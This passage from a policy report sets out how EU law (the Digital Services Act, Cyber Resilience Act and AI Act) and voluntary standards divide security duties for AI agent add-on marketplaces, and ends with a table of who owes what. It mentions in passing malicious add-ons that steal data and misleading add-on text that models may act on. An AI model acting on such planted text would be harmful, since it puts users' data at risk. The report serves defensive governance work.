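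**Trader traceability.** Articles 30 to 32 apply to platforms where consumers can make distance contracts with traders. The operator must collect each trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account details and any trade register number, then make its best efforts to check them. If it learns that a trader has sold something illegal, it must inform consumers who bought it in the previous six months. If it doesn't have contact details for all of those consumers, it must publish the information instead. Ireland's consumer regulator enforces these articles for platforms with their main EU headquarters there, according to CCPC's *The Digital Services Act*.

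The traceability rules may not cover many add-ons. A user who installs the free notes plugin may have made her contract on the notes company's own website rather than through the marketplace. The finance team can't rely on these rules either, because the Act defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession.

Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the rules on recommendations, complaints and traders, but not from Articles 16 and 17. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties to manage systemic risks once the European Commission designates them. A directory inside a popular assistant could fall above or below that threshold depending on whether the Commission counts everyone who uses the assistant or only those who open the directory.

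### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places duties mainly on the *manufacturer*, meaning whoever develops a product with digital elements and markets it under their own name. Such products include software, even free software, if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Act excludes open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise.

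Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. TechTarget gives the compromise of sensitive data and the introduction of malicious code as examples of severe incidents. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this reporting duty includes products already on the EU market.

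The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the reporting deadlines. Suppose the notes company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its local server. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. The company submits each report once, through a shared platform. The platform passes it to national security response teams and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the Commission doesn't list the catalogue as a recipient.

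The reporting platform doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. The manufacturer therefore has to keep its own evidence of when the 24-hour reporting period began.

Whether an add-on counts as a product depends partly on where it runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's guidance includes software that users obtain and run on their own systems, but excludes software that they only access remotely. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

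On that reading, the notes company's remote server isn't a product by itself. If the company also distributes the local version, that package is probably a product, even if it is free, because it supports a paid service. The remote server would then be covered too, since the local version needs it to fetch notes. Offering a second way to install the same add-on could therefore change the company's duties.

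It is less clear whether the Act covers plugin packages and skills. Users download them, but the Act defines software as computer code, and a package may contain only a server address and written instructions. A bundled script is plainly code. SKILL.md might also count as code because an agent acts on it, but this is untested.

A separate directive on network security covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, so a small publisher with only a remote server could fall outside both laws. The reporting duty also helps mainly with honest publishers, since someone who built an add-on to steal invoices is unlikely to report it.

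Under the Act, a catalogue's operator is a *distributor*, a company with duties of its own, only if it supplies software in the course of a commercial activity. Hosting software on an open repository isn't enough. The MCP Registry probably isn't a distributor, but the operator of a directory inside a paid assistant might be. The Act applies most clearly to a downloaded client such as Claude Code, which is a commercial product. If attackers exploited a flaw like Plugin4Shell in it, its maker would have to report that.

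From December 2027, the Act could also affect updates. A new feature that changes a product's original functions and increases its security risk can count as a *substantial modification*, which requires a new assessment. Adding `delete_note` to the local version might qualify, even if the same tool passes OpenAI's automated checks within a day.

A related directive makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for damage caused by defective products, including those that lack security updates. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the finance team's employer would have to rely on contracts or other national law to recover business losses.

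### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Searching notes or reconciling invoices wouldn't normally be high-risk, so the Act does little for the finance team.

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a tool for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Tools released publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The rule suits suppliers that negotiate with the provider, but it is hard to apply when an employer adds a plugin from a catalogue to a recruitment assistant, because the assistant's provider may not know that the plugin exists.

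### Voluntary standards

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until 9 March 2026 on the security of AI agents and how to measure it. Bouzoukas saw this as a chance to get marketplace duties into the definition of a secure agent, but a request for comments doesn't require anything of operators.

OWASP, the non-profit that publishes the list of language-model risks used in *ClawdPwned*, has published security guidance for MCP. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) places it among "subjective administrative guidelines". An organisation can use such guidance to write its own rules, but a client can't use it to decide whether to load a particular add-on.

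Li and colleagues report that MCP and the skill format now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The move gives other companies a neutral place to develop what Anthropic began, but it didn't make review mandatory. Li and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell whether a sandbox around a skill is strict enough, because the skill doesn't have to declare what it needs.

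None of these bodies' standards requires an add-on to carry provenance, permissions and review status together in a form that software can read. The formats contain only parts of this:

| Format | Provenance | Permissions | Review status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and its registry | The registry requires a namespace that the publisher has proved it controls | Optional annotations, and access scopes where a server uses OAuth | No required field |
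| Skills | No required field | Optional `allowed-tools` list, which doesn't restrict the skill | No required field |
| Agent Plugins 1.0 | Optional author and repository fields, which nobody has to verify | No field | No field |

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to produce a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list will help authorities trace a vulnerable component, but it won't cover what an add-on may access or who has reviewed it.

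Better provenance records would not solve the problem of misleading text. Badhe and Tiwari note that signatures and bills of materials can verify a package's integrity but not how a model will interpret its description. A useful review record would therefore identify the exact text the reviewer checked, when, and how.

Buyers can set their own terms for marketplaces without waiting for a standard. Bouzoukas suggests that governments use procurement contracts to demand records and response times from any marketplace involved in a public service. The Cyber Resilience Act allows this, since it lets public and private buyers set stricter security requirements for the products they purchase or use.

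### Who owes what

The table divides the duties among the four parties. References to EU law apply only where the relevant act covers the catalogue or add-on.

| Duty | Responsible party | Evidence required | Present basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the publisher | Catalogue operator | Proof of identity or domain control, and the account behind each version | Digital Services Act, Article 30, for larger consumer marketplaces; otherwise the operator's rules |
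| Describe access accurately | Publisher | Tool definitions, requested scopes and privacy policy | Directory rules, and data-protection law for personal data |
| Review before listing | Catalogue operator | The version checked, the date and the method | Voluntary |
| Explain rankings and suggestions | Catalogue operator | The main criteria and reasons for their relative importance | Digital Services Act, Article 27, for larger platforms |
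| Limit access at work | The organisation that enables the add-on | Allowlist, approvals and granted scopes | Internal policy and contracts, and data-protection law for personal data |
| Record calls and restrict risky actions | Client maker | The tool, version, access, time and destination of each call | Mostly voluntary; part of Bouzoukas's proposal |
| Act on reports of illegal add-ons | Catalogue operator | The notice, the decision and the time of each | Digital Services Act, Article 16 |
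| Give publishers reasons for removal | Catalogue operator | A statement with the facts, the grounds and the routes of appeal | Digital Services Act, Article 17 |
| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Publisher of commercial software that users run themselves, including the client's maker | The time of awareness and each report sent | Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 |
| Stop a harmful add-on | Client maker, at the operator's request or on its own initiative | The time of the block, and a test showing that calls fail | Mostly voluntary; part of Bouzoukas's proposal |
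| Notify the people affected | Catalogue operator, with the client's maker | Who had the add-on, and when they received the message | Digital Services Act, Article 32, for illegal products sold to consumers through larger platforms; otherwise mostly voluntary |
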